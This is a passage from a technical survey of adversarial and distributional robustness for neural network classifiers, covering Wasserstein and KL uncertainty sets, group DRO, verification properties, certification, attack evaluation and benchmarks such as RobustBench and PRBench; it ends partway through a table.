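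One remedy is to extend the probability distribution to a larger family of sets that includes all these expansions. In Euclidean space, a second remedy is to use the sets with a well-defined volume, because expanding such a set by a closed ball always gives another one. A third remedy is to use the closed expansion, which also includes the limit points. This slightly exceeds the attacker's budget. For example, the closed expansion of the open interval from 0 to 1 includes the point −ε, which is more than ε away from every point in the interval. If both classes have densities, these extra points have zero probability.

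This problem shouldn't affect tests of an ordinary two-class network. The network's score is a continuous function of the input, so each decision region is either open or closed, which makes the adversarial risk well defined. The problem matters for proofs about all possible classifiers, such as those on the smallest attainable adversarial risk, and Pydi and Jog report that ignoring it has led to incorrect proofs.

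### An average budget allows much more than a maximum

A W1 attacker can leave most inputs alone and use the whole budget on a few. In the threshold example, inputs just above 6 take the least budget to attack, because an input at 6 + u only has to move by u to be mislabelled. An input below 5 has to move up to 6, a distance of at least 1. The best strategy is to attack every input that needs a move of at most t, with t as large as the budget allows.

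For t up to 1, the attacker moves only the inputs between 6 and 6 + t. This raises the error to 0.10 + t/10, and the average move over all inputs is t²/20. A W1 radius of 0.0125 therefore gives t = 0.5 and an error of 0.15. Reaching the same error under W∞ takes a radius of 0.5, which is forty times as large.

For t between 1 and 4, the attacker also moves the inputs from 6 − t to 5. All inputs from 6 − t to 6 + t now end up as errors, so the error is 0.2t. The average move is

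(1/10)·[t²/2 + (t² − 1)/2] = (t² − 0.5)/10.

At a W1 radius of 0.5, t² is 5.5, so t is about 2.345, and the error is about 0.469. The table lists two more cases.

| Ball | Radius | Longest move t | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| W2 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.324 |
| W1 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.469 |
| W1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 |
| W1 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Khim and Loh prove that at equal radius, the W∞ risk is never higher than the risk for any other Wasserstein distance. An average can't exceed the maximum, so every distribution in the W∞ ball is also in the balls of the same radius for the other distances.

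Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, give an estimate of this difference for real networks. For a small radius δ, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of order p rises by about

δ · (E[‖∇ₓL‖^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and the gradient's length is measured in the norm dual to the one that limits the perturbation. For W∞, q is 1 and the formula gives the average gradient length. For W2, q is 2 and it gives the root mean square, which is larger unless all gradients have the same length. If half of the images have gradients of length 0 and the other half of length 2, the W∞ estimate is δ and the W2 estimate is 1.41δ.

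The formula also yields an attack that moves each image a distance proportional to its gradient length raised to the power q − 1. With q = 1, all images with a non-zero gradient move equally far, and for ℓ∞ perturbations the attack reduces to FGSM or, with repeated steps, PGD. With a W2 budget, it should move images with large gradients farther. With the usual losses, the attack wastes budget on images that the network already mislabels, so Bai and colleagues use a modified loss that leaves those images alone. They say that earlier papers motivated their training methods with distributional attackers but tested the networks only against pointwise attacks. Such tests provide little evidence about robustness to an average budget.

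The stricter requirement may also be unnecessarily conservative. Khim and Loh compare bounds on the adversarial and Wasserstein losses for a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with labels −1 and 1 and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). An attack within distance ε can lower y·f(x) by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is again the dual norm. They bound the adversarial loss on a training sample by the clean loss plus ε‖w‖ times the fraction of examples whose loss is positive after the worst perturbation. The bound for a Wasserstein ball adds the full ε‖w‖, however many examples the attacker can affect. If a good robust classifier exists, that fraction is small and the Wasserstein bound is much too high.

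### Changing the weights without moving any input

In a KL ball, an attacker can raise the error without moving a single point. Suppose the misclassified inputs in the threshold example, from 5 to 6, become more common and make up 25% of the data instead of 10%. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the density of all misclassified inputs by 2.5 and that of all others by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.833. Unequal weights within either group would increase the divergence without increasing the error. The divergence is

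0.25·ln(2.5) + 0.75·ln(0.833) ≈ 0.229 − 0.137 = 0.092.

A KL radius of about 0.092 therefore allows an error of 0.25. The new distribution isn't in any Wasserstein ball with fixed labels, because the share of inputs with label 1 has risen from 0.50 to 0.583, and moving inputs can't change that share. Conversely, moving the points in a finite sample even slightly makes the KL divergence infinite, so a guarantee for one type of ball doesn't imply a guarantee for the other.

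The calculation uses only the clean error of 0.10, not the location of the errors. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider all f-divergences, which include KL and measure the difference between Q and P as the average of g(q/p) under P for some convex function g with g(1) = 0. They show that, with the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error over such a ball rises with the clean error, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest clean error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so the robust objective selects the same classifiers as ordinary training.

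The proof uses the same idea as above. For an attacker who can only change weights, inputs differ only in whether the classifier gets them right. The best attack gives all misclassified inputs the same extra weight, and the clean error determines how much extra weight the radius allows. At a KL radius of 0.092, the worst-case error reaches 1 only for classifiers with a clean error above about 0.91, so the exception hardly matters in practice.

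The problem can persist with the smoother losses usually used in training, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that for common losses, with no limit on the choice of classifier and full knowledge of P, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. For a differentiable model with a single output, any stationary point of the robust objective on a training sample is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on examples with high losses, which makes the classifier sensitive to outliers such as wrongly labelled examples. It can make the training loss robust, but not necessarily the error rate. The result is less discouraging for regression, where the same loss is often used for both training and testing.

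Hu and colleagues trace the collapse to the 0–1 loss and to the freedom to reweight every example separately, and they propose adding structure to the set of shifts. Group DRO is one way to do so. If group g has error e(g) and weight w(g), the overall error is the sum of w(g)·e(g), which is never higher than the largest e(g). If every mixture of the groups is allowed, the objective therefore becomes

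minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[L(θ, x, y), given group g].

Comparing the threshold classifier with a second classifier shows how much the choice of set matters. The second classifier is wrong only on 100 stripes of width 0.01, one in the middle of each interval of length 0.1. Both classifiers have a clean error of 0.10. One group contains the inputs below 5, and the other contains the inputs from 5 upward.

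| Worst case over | Switches at 6 | Errors in 100 stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL ball, radius 0.092 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All mixtures of the two groups | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| W1 ball, radius 0.0125 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| W∞ ball, radius 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The two classifiers score the same under the KL objective. The striped classifier does better under the group objective because its errors are spread evenly over the groups, while the threshold classifier makes all its errors in one group. The threshold classifier does much better under the Wasserstein objectives because every input has a stripe nearby. All of these objectives have been called distributional robustness, so the term is of little use unless the set of distributions is stated.

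Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of known groups. It does not help if a new hospital is unlike any of the old ones, or if the model makes many errors on a small subgroup that is not labelled as its own group.

### A price for moving inputs

Maximising over every distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn it into a separate problem for each example. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving x to x′, for instance the squared distance, and let r be the largest average cost allowed. Instead of a budget, give the attacker a price γ per unit of cost. The highest loss that the attacker can achieve at x, after paying for the move, is

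φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [L(θ, x′, y) − γ·c(x, x′)].

The worst-case loss over the ball then satisfies

max over Q in the ball of E_Q[L] = min over γ ≥ 0 of [γr + E_P[φ(x, y)]].

The right-hand side is at least as large as the left because, by the definition of φ, the loss at any shifted input x′ is at most φ(x, y) + γ·c(x, x′). Averaging over a coupling with average cost r bounds the expected loss by E[φ] + γr for any γ ≥ 0. Minimizing this bound over γ gives exact equality by a duality theorem, which Sinha and colleagues state for continuous losses and costs.

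The formula also gives the right answer in the threshold example, with distance as the cost, even though the 0–1 loss isn't continuous. For r = 0.0125, take γ = 2. Inputs from 5 to 6 are already errors, so φ is 1. For an input at 6 + u, φ is 1 − 2u up to u = 0.5 and 0 beyond, where the penalty for moving, 2u, exceeds the loss of 1 from an error. Inputs below 5 would have to move at least 1 to become errors, so φ is also 0. The average of φ is 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125, and adding γr = 0.025 gives 0.15, as before. Setting γ to 1 or 4 gives 0.1625, a valid but looser upper bound.

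For training, Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of choosing r in advance. Each step draws an example, uses gradient ascent to find the x′ that maximises the loss minus a penalty for moving the input, and updates θ on that x′. This resembles PGD training, but PGD gives every input the same maximum distance, whereas here each input moves until going farther would increase the penalty more than the loss.

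The main advantage is that the inner problem can become easy to solve. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most K, and the transport cost is strongly convex (it curves upward at least as fast as half the squared distance). If γ exceeds K, γ times the cost curves upward more than the loss can, so the loss minus γ times the cost has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training then converges at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems. In a simple implementation, it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

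The same formula gives a certificate for the trained network. For any r, the sum of γr, the average of φ over the training sample, and an allowance for sampling error is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the ball. The bound is tightest when r equals the average transport cost of the attacker's moves on the training sample under penalty γ. With cross-entropy, dividing the bound by ln 2 also bounds the error rate, as in Zhang and colleagues' result.

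This certificate is guaranteed to hold only if gradient ascent finds the true inner maximum. Otherwise φ is too low, and so is the bound. A high penalty on moving inputs avoids this, but the attacker then moves them less, so the guarantee covers a smaller radius. Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. The method also requires smooth activation functions. With the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), the loss has kinks and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Even with a smooth network, K may be very large, and checking the curvature at the training examples verifies the condition only approximately.

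### From adversarial risk to error after a shift

Most published robustness results are for pointwise attacks, so it would be useful to convert them into guarantees for an average shift. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, do this with a simple inequality. If the shifted distribution is within W1 distance μ of the original, then for every R > 0,

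error after the shift ≤ adversarial risk at radius R + μ/R.

The derivation pairs each original input x with a shifted input x′ so that the average distance is μ. (If no pairing attains the smallest average, the derivation uses one slightly above μ and takes the limit.) If f is wrong at x′, then either x′ is within R of x, so x has an error within R, or x′ is farther away. The first case has probability at most the adversarial risk at radius R. By Markov's inequality, the second has probability at most μ/R, because if more than that fraction of inputs moved farther than R, the average distance would exceed μ. Campi and colleagues credit earlier work with the argument.

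In the threshold example, the adversarial risk at R = 0.5 is 0.15. For a shift of μ = 0.05, the bound is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, while the true worst case is 0.20. For μ = 0.5, the bound is 1.15, which is uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 1.

R is a free parameter, so one can choose it to minimize the bound. For μ = 0.05, the best choice is R ≈ 0.71, which lowers the bound only to 0.241. For μ = 0.5, the best choice is R ≈ 1.58, which gives a bound of 0.632, compared with a true worst case of 0.469. The bound for μ = 0.5 is informative again, but only because the adversarial risk at the larger radius is known.

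For images, μ/R is usually too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose we know a network's adversarial risk at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. To keep μ/R at 0.05 or less, μ must be at most 0.4/255, so the largest change to any colour value in a picture can average at most 0.4 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. A new camera would probably change most pictures far more than that. The bound therefore proves a link between adversarial robustness and distribution shift but gives almost no protection against the natural shifts that people care about. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarially trained networks do better under natural shifts.

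Campi and colleagues' original contribution is a bound on the adversarial risk that uses only the training sample. They count the training examples for which the model either fails somewhere in the attacked region or lies exactly at the edge of failing on a perturbed version used in training. With high probability, a known function of this count is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, whatever the data distribution. The user can try several values of R on the same data, but trying h values multiplies the permitted probability that the bound fails by h. The theorem requires convex training problems, such as those in support vector methods, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

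### Shifts that the training data cannot reveal

The radius of a Wasserstein ball is a guess about the future, and guarding against too many distributions can also do harm. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study the loss under the distribution that the model actually meets, which they call the target environment, instead of the worst loss in the ball. They assume a bounded loss that changes by at most K per unit of distance in the data. Let J be the lowest expected loss achievable on the source distribution and μ the W1 distance from source to target. Apart from sampling error, their bounds on the target loss are equivalent to the following:

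| Method | Upper bound on target loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | J + Kμ |
| Wasserstein DRO with radius r | J + K·max(0, μ − r) + penalty(r) |
| Robust satisficing with tolerance a | J + kμ + a |

The penalty for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is how much the worst distribution in the ball raises the loss of the best source model. This penalty grows with the radius r, while the other term in the bound shrinks until the ball includes the target distribution. Earlier bounds only got worse as r grew, so they gave no reason to choose a positive radius.

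Robust satisficing sets a target loss instead of a radius: the minimum average training loss plus a tolerance *a*. It selects the model whose loss above that target rises most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. The slope *k* is never larger than *K*.

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one method doesn't prove that it does better. The penalty can be as high as Kr, and then DRO has no advantage over ordinary training. This happens in an example from Li and colleagues, where the model is a single number m between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − mz|, and z is always 1 in the source data. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both give m = 1, while satisficing with a tolerance of 0.1 gives m = 0.9. If z rises to 1.2, the loss is 0.20 for m = 1 and 0.08 for m = 0.9. If z falls to 0.8, the losses are 0.20 and 0.28, respectively.

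The better method depends on what one knows about the shift. Li and colleagues favour DRO when the shift's size is known but its direction is not. They find that satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. Their experiments are on stocking and ordering problems, not neural networks.

The assumption about the loss also excludes the error rate. In the threshold example, a small W1 shift of μ can raise the error by √(μ/5), which is 0.05 at μ = 0.0125. For any fixed K, this increase exceeds Kμ when μ is small enough, so no such linear bound can hold.

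Sometimes no choice of radius helps, because the training data don't determine which distributions belong in the set. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyses this problem for linear regression. The inputs shift between environments while the true coefficients stay the same, and hidden factors may influence both the inputs and the outcome. The training data determine the true coefficients only in directions in which the inputs have shifted. Several sets of coefficients therefore fit the training data equally well but imply different losses if the test data shift in a new direction.

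The robust risk is then only partially identified, meaning that the training data narrow it down to a range. Kostin and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case robust risk, which takes the maximum over the possible shifts and also over all coefficients that fit the training data. For new directions, this adds

s·(C + ‖b‖)²

to the squared loss. Here, s is the strength of the new shift, C is the largest possible length of the unknown part of the true coefficients, and b is the part of the model's coefficients that lies in the new directions. If C is 1 and the model has a coefficient of 0.5 in a new direction, the true coefficient might be −1, which makes the prediction wrong by 1.5 per unit of shift and adds 2.25s. A coefficient of 0 adds only s.

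For large new shifts, the best model therefore ignores the new directions. Its worst-case loss still grows in proportion to s, and no algorithm can prevent this without more information. The loss generally grows faster for ordinary least squares and for anchor regression, an existing method for known shift directions. If all the shifts are in new directions, the losses of these two methods grow at the same rate, so anchor regression loses its advantage over ordinary least squares.

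Kostin and colleagues also tested this on gene-expression data from single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells with one of those three genes knocked out, then tested on mixtures of cells with the same knockout and cells with a different one. When the test data contained only the training knockout, anchor regression and a related method did best. As the share of unseen knockouts grew, the existing methods fell further behind the new one, although real gene activity may not follow the linear model that the theory assumes.

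## Checking a robustness claim by proof, attack or sampling

Most tools for checking robustness work on one input at a time, so they need a property that is either true or false of the network around that input. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four such properties. Let x₀ be an input with true label y, let f(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, and let x range over all inputs within distance ε of x₀:

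- Classification robustness: class y has the highest score at every x.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of class y is above a fixed number η at every x.
- Standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ at every x.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ at every x.

Classification robustness is the corrupted-instance test applied to a whole ball. Standard and Lipschitz robustness don't refer to the true label at all.

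### Which property implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because ‖x − x₀‖ is at most ε. The converse is false. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.001 from x₀ and then stays flat. The network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.1, but it satisfies Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 100.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since the other classes then share less than half of the probability. At η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the correct class could have 0.42 and a wrong one 0.45. The converse also fails. If the correct class has 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the label is correct, but the strong property is violated at η = 0.52, the value that Casadio and colleagues use.

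Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 7 that the network recognises with a probability of only 51%. If a perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label may change to 9 even though the scores have hardly changed. A perturbation that raises it to 91% changes the scores a lot but leaves the label the same.

Knowing the top class's lead at x₀ closes part of this gap. When the output change is measured as the largest change in any one score, standard robustness implies classification robustness if class y leads every other class by more than 2δ at x₀. The score of y can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ, so y stays first.

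Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification properties because they can contradict themselves near a true class boundary. In the threshold example, the inputs 4.9 and 5.1 have different labels, but their perturbation sets both contain 5.0. This is a good reason not to train for these properties on ambiguous data, but standard robustness can't replace them where the label matters.

### Satisfaction, security and accuracy

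For any of these properties, Casadio and colleagues define three scores over a dataset:

- Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs for which the property holds at every point in the ball.
- Constraint security is the share of inputs for which a particular attack finds no violation.
- Constraint accuracy is the average share of randomly drawn points in the ball at which the condition holds.

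Satisfaction can't exceed security or accuracy, because neither an attack nor a random sample can find a violation where none exists. Security can be higher or lower than accuracy, because a weak attack can miss violations that random sampling finds.

In the threshold example, the constraint satisfaction for classification robustness is 0.85 and the expected constraint accuracy under uniform noise is 0.90. Constraint security depends on the attack. Trying both ends of each perturbation interval finds every violation and gives 0.85. PGD gives 0.90 because the classifier's output is constant on each side of 6, so the gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point.

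### An experiment with a verifier

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with two fully connected layers on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and on ten classes of German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. They trained each network to minimise cross-entropy, and for most of them added a penalty for violating one of the properties at points found by PGD. Perturbations could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1, with δ = 10 and L = 10.

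They then ran Marabou, a program that tries to prove properties of neural networks, on 200 test images per dataset. To make this feasible, they cut the hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30. The table shows constraint satisfaction for each combination of training and property.

| Dataset and training | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
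| Fashion-MNIST, strong classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, strong classification | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, standard | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

Lipschitz training on Fashion-MNIST gave 100% standard robustness but only 34% classification robustness. With δ = 10, standard robustness allows each score to move by up to 10, so it guarantees the label only where the correct class's score is more than 20 above every other. Lipschitz training penalises steep slopes, which does not create such gaps and may well shrink them.

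The same network never satisfied Lipschitz robustness, the property it was trained for, but that property had the stricter of the two thresholds. At ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 allows an output change of at most 1, a tenth of what δ = 10 allows. It must also hold at tiny distances, where the effects of all 784 pixels add up. To keep the total slope below 10, a pixel's average effect on a score must be below about 0.013. Every ReLU network satisfies the property for some large enough L, so the zeros depend on the choice of L = 10.

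Some of the zeros may also be due to the verifier's limits, because Casadio and colleagues say it is not yet feasible for verifiers like Marabou to check Lipschitz robustness. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues had the same problem in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), with a tiny network that steers a seed-shaped drone. They could not include the input distance in the formula, so they checked that the output changes by at most L/ε, which is a much weaker bound than the Lε that Lipschitz robustness implies. For L = ε = 0.01, it allows a change of 1 instead of 0.0001, so the 100% success rate at that setting is weak evidence of Lipschitz robustness. Some of the stricter queries timed out.

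Strong classification training barely helped in the table, possibly because Marabou can't handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The networks instead produced scores between −100 and 100, where a score above 0.52 doesn't guarantee the label.

Under random sampling, by contrast, constraint accuracy was 100% for standard robustness and above 98% for strong classification robustness, which was too high to be useful for comparing networks. PGD attacks were more informative, showing that with 100 hidden neurons, the Lipschitz-trained network resisted attacks on both standard and Lipschitz robustness better than the network trained for standard robustness.

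### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk. For one network, one test set and one perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy because every successful attack is a real violation, though an attack can miss violations. Proofs give a lower bound because a correct proof rules out all violations, though a proof attempt can fail on a robust input. If the two bounds meet, they give the exact robust accuracy on that test set. An estimate for the whole data distribution still has sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds.

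Random draws bound a different quantity, the failure probability under the noise that produced them. Suppose this probability is p for a given image. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is roughly 3/n. The bound is about 0.3% for 1,000 draws, and supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million draws. For probabilistic robustness (correctness on all but a fraction ρ of the noise) at ρ = 0.01, 299 draws without a failure are enough for one image. Making the claim for 10,000 images at once with the same overall confidence takes 1,215 draws per image, again without a failure.

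None of this limits what an attacker can do, as the stripe added to the threshold classifier showed. If that stripe were 0.0001 wide, a thousand points drawn uniformly from within 0.5 of its centre would all miss it about 90% of the time.

Sampling can support a worst-case guarantee if the classifier itself uses noise. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified ℓ2 radius of this voting classifier as

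(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. If p₂ = 1 − p₁, this is σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁), the same as Ford and colleagues' half-space formula. That formula was only an approximation for the original network, but here it is a guarantee for the vote.

If 1,000 draws with σ = 0.1 all give the same label, then p₁ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 0.27. Every prediction requires many runs of the network, though, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the network without the noise.

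### A certificate from a margin

Lipschitz certificates avoid sampling. Suppose the whole score function changes by at most L per unit of input distance, everywhere and not just around one input. Let the margin be the highest score minus the second-highest. For ℓ2 perturbations, the label can't change within the radius

margin / (L√2).

This is because moving the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most Lr in Euclidean length. The gap between two scores shrinks most when the higher one falls and the lower one rises by Lr/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2·Lr. The label cannot change as long as √2·Lr is less than the margin.

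For a 1-Lipschitz network (L = 1) with a margin of 1.41, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.41/√2, or about 1.0. This is too small for the usual CIFAR-10 test, which allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, because an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/√3072, or about 4.6/255. When perturbations and score changes are both measured in ℓ∞, the radius formula has 2 in place of √2, which matches the 2δ rule above.

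The margin comes from a single run of the network, but L is harder to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all layers gives an upper bound on L. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary network, the product is usually much larger than L, so the certified radii are tiny.

Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict each layer, typically so that it can't stretch any vector. They are also trained to have large margins, for example with the loss max(0, L√2·ε − margin), where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

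Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, are not Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

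A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that the network also labels correctly. Even then, the certified label can still be wrong after a perturbation that changes the image's true class, as with Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST digits.

The program that computes the certificate can also be wrong. A common algorithm estimates a matrix's stretching factor by approaching it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one published certifier revealed exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

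### Why exact verification is hard

A complete verifier always either proves the property or returns a counterexample. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its input along unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear, so linear programming quickly finds any violation in an ℓ∞ ball. But k neurons have up to 2ᵏ such patterns, about a billion for 30 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100.

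Wurm (2024) proves in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that checking classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness under ℓ∞ is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the network's size. If the property fails, knowing which ReLUs are on and off at a counterexample makes the failure easy to confirm, which puts the problem in co-NP. This argument doesn't extend to ℓ2, because the boundary of an ℓ2 ball isn't linear.

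This hardness result concerns the worst case. Wurm's proof uses networks built to encode logical puzzles, and a trained network may be easier to verify. Practical verifiers skip many patterns, or replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one. The second approach is faster, but the verifier may return "unknown" for a robust input, so reports should keep "unknown" separate from "violated".

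### When an attack is too weak

*PRBench* tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to minimize CVaR, the average loss over the worst few noise samples. The network was 33.45% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% accurate under a 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack. Testing with PGD alone would have wrongly counted a third of the images as robust.

This is often due to gradient masking, where the gradient is zero or misleading even though errors are close by, as happened with PGD in the threshold example. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients.

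In tests of published defences, the best single attack in this set improved on the originally reported evaluation in 45 of 49 cases. No single attack was reliable on every defence. On one defence, PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. Even for the most reliable of the four attacks, the largest such gap was almost 12 points.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an extra component in front that masks gradients. Gradient-free attacks still worked on a single such network, but not on randomized ensembles of them. The paper estimates that these ensembles would score close to the best AutoAttack results, although their accuracy is virtually zero under adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence.

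### Current scores

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It aims to show the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved against each model. Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest model was from 2024. These were the most robust models:

| Dataset | Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
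|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use the same method, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method, also tested an attack adapted to it on a smaller network. This attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but the modified network still improved significantly on the unmodified one.

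Certified figures are much lower. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports better results than earlier Lipschitz networks on every measure it compares except CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where the older AOL Large leads with 49.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LipNeXt improves on the 12.1% that the earlier BRONet reached at the largest radius.

The 49.0% certified for AOL Large and the 87.28% under attack for the leaderboard's best model come from different networks, so the true robust accuracy of either one need not lie between them. AOL Large may be less robust than the other model, or its certificates may be too cautious, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the gap. Running AutoAttack on AOL Large at the same radius would give an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

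### PRBench and the choice of denominator

*PRBench* compares the probabilistic and adversarial robustness of 229 models, covering seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. Six are forms of adversarial training, and others use random noise or CVaR. A hybrid method, close to Zhao's proposal, runs PGD from several starting points to look for wide regions of errors.

For each model, the benchmark measures clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, average accuracy under noise, and the share of images that the model labels correctly under at least 99% of noise samples. It also records training time and the differences between training and test scores. Both noise measures exclude images that the model mislabels without noise.

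This choice affects the ranking. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per colour value. The last column multiplies the benchmark's score by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly without noise and still labels correctly under at least 99% of the noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | 99% of noise, correct images only | 99% of noise, all images |
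|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| Hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually more than methods designed for it. This is true for images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation. But when all images are counted, PGD training ranks last in the table and training on uniform noise ranks first, because PGD-trained models mislabel far more unperturbed images.

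The benchmark paper excludes those images so that a network doesn't get credit for keeping the same wrong prediction when an image is perturbed, and it criticises Robey and colleagues' code for including them. But both measures compare the prediction with the true label, so an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure, and including it lowers the score.

The results differ under stronger noise. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, four times the training limit, the share of predictions that are correct both before and after the noise is 79.5% for PGD training and 66.4% for training on uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise matches PGD training, at 79.6%, and takes far less computation. Noise training needs about 3 seconds per pass through the data, PGD training about 30, and the hybrid method 160.

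If the claim concerns mild random noise and no attacker, these results favour noise training. *PRBench* also ranks the methods by a combined score, and adversarial training leads that ranking. The score gives equal weight to accuracy, both kinds of robustness, generalisation and training time, but few users will want exactly those weights.

### Evidence for each objective

The evidence for a robustness claim has to match the claim's objective. The table covers claims that specify the perturbation set, the test for errors and any noise distribution.

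| Objective | Valid evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label under every perturbation of one input | Proof from a sound verifier, or a certificate at a correctly labelled input | Failed attacks, random draws |
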